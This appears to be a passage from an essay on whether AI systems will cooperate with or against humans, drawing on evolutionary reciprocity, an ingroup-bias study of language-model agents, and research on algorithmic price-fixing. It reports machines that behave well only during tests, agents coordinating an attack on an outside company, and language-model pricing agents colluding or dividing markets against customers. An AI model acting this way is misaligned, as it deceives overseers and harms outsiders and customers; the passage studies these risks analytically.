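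The robot experiments support Boudry on one point, which is that the breeder's choice can decide whether altruism evolves. Unrelated robots evolved to help each other when the experimenters bred from the best teams instead of the best individuals. However, breeders get only the traits they select for. Boudry mentions that some dogs are bred to be aggressive towards other animals but not towards their owners. A company that buys a negotiating agent may similarly want it to be loyal to the company and hard on everyone else. Domestication protects the owner, but it protects outsiders only if the owner cares about them or the law requires it. Breeders can also select only for what they can observe, so a machine that behaves well only during tests might pass.

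Another objection to Hendrycks is that a habit can outlast the conditions that made it useful. Machines might learn to help people while people still have plenty to offer, then keep helping when they no longer do, especially if laws and institutions had developed around the habit. Or they might learn a general willingness to help that covers people too. Human kindness often extends to animals that will never repay it, although our treatment of farm animals suggests that nobody should rely on such kindness.

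Some language models already favour people. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 agents into two arbitrary groups and had each agent split points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 options. Agents gave more to a recipient from their own group than to one from the other group. This bias disappeared when the prompt described everyone in the other group as human. Wang and colleagues attribute the bias to patterns in human writing, and its disappearance to a norm about people that the models also learnt. Reciprocity can't explain why the bias disappeared, since the agents had no prospect of repayment. However, the humans existed only in the prompt, and the agents gave up nothing by splitting the points.

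An essay from the Foresight Institute is more optimistic about machines in the long run. It starts from upstream reciprocity, in which a machine passes on the help it has received without needing to know whether the next recipient can repay. This could help people, although a person who can do nothing for machines ends the chain just as a defector does. The essay's main hope is that intelligent creatures can design incentives that solve problems evolution leaves unsolved, and that machines might keep the consciences we give them once they understood what a conscience is for. It argues that living in a society of people with consciences is better than living as a psychopath among psychopaths.

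In the donation game this compares a payoff of 4 with a payoff of 0, and few would disagree. The harder comparison is between a helper and a lone defector among helpers, who gets 5. Machines clever enough to design good incentives could close that gap by punishing defectors, but they would design the incentives for themselves. Whether people benefited would again depend on whether the machines counted them.

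### When outsiders pay for cooperation

Cooperation among machines can also harm people directly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, many agents from one laboratory coordinated an attack on an outside company. Price-fixing by programs is a more ordinary case, and researchers have studied it for longer.

Suppose two sellers charge a high price and earn 5 each per week. If one undercuts the other, it takes the whole profit of 10 that week, but its rival then cuts its price too and neither earns anything afterwards. For a seller with a weekly discount factor of γ, keeping the price high is worth 5/(1 − γ), which is more than the 10 from undercutting if γ is above 0.5, so the seller keeps the price high. This is direct reciprocity, and it benefits the sellers while their customers pay more.

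According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that Q-learning programs could learn to set prices above competitive levels, and Fish and colleagues have since investigated whether language-model agents do this without being told to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes simulated firms, run by language models, that divided several markets among themselves without exchanging messages. It also describes platforms and sellers that independently learnt to exploit the biases of language models shopping for customers, so having an agent of one's own does not always protect a customer enough.

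Differences between sellers can make collusion harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents, and finds that collusion is harder to sustain when some are less patient than others. In the example above, a seller with γ = 0.9 gets 50 by keeping the price high, which is more than the 10 it would get by undercutting. A seller with γ = 0.4 gets only 8.3 by keeping the price high, so it undercuts. Companies that all rent the same model and give it similar instructions would lack this safeguard.

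A reputation system among the sellers could make matters worse. If they counted a price cut as a refusal to help, the seller that treated its customers best would get the worst reputation, and the others could justify refusing to deal with it. Such a norm could be as stable as any of the leading eight, with every seller correctly telling good partners from bad ones. Customers could change that reputation only if their opinions affected it.
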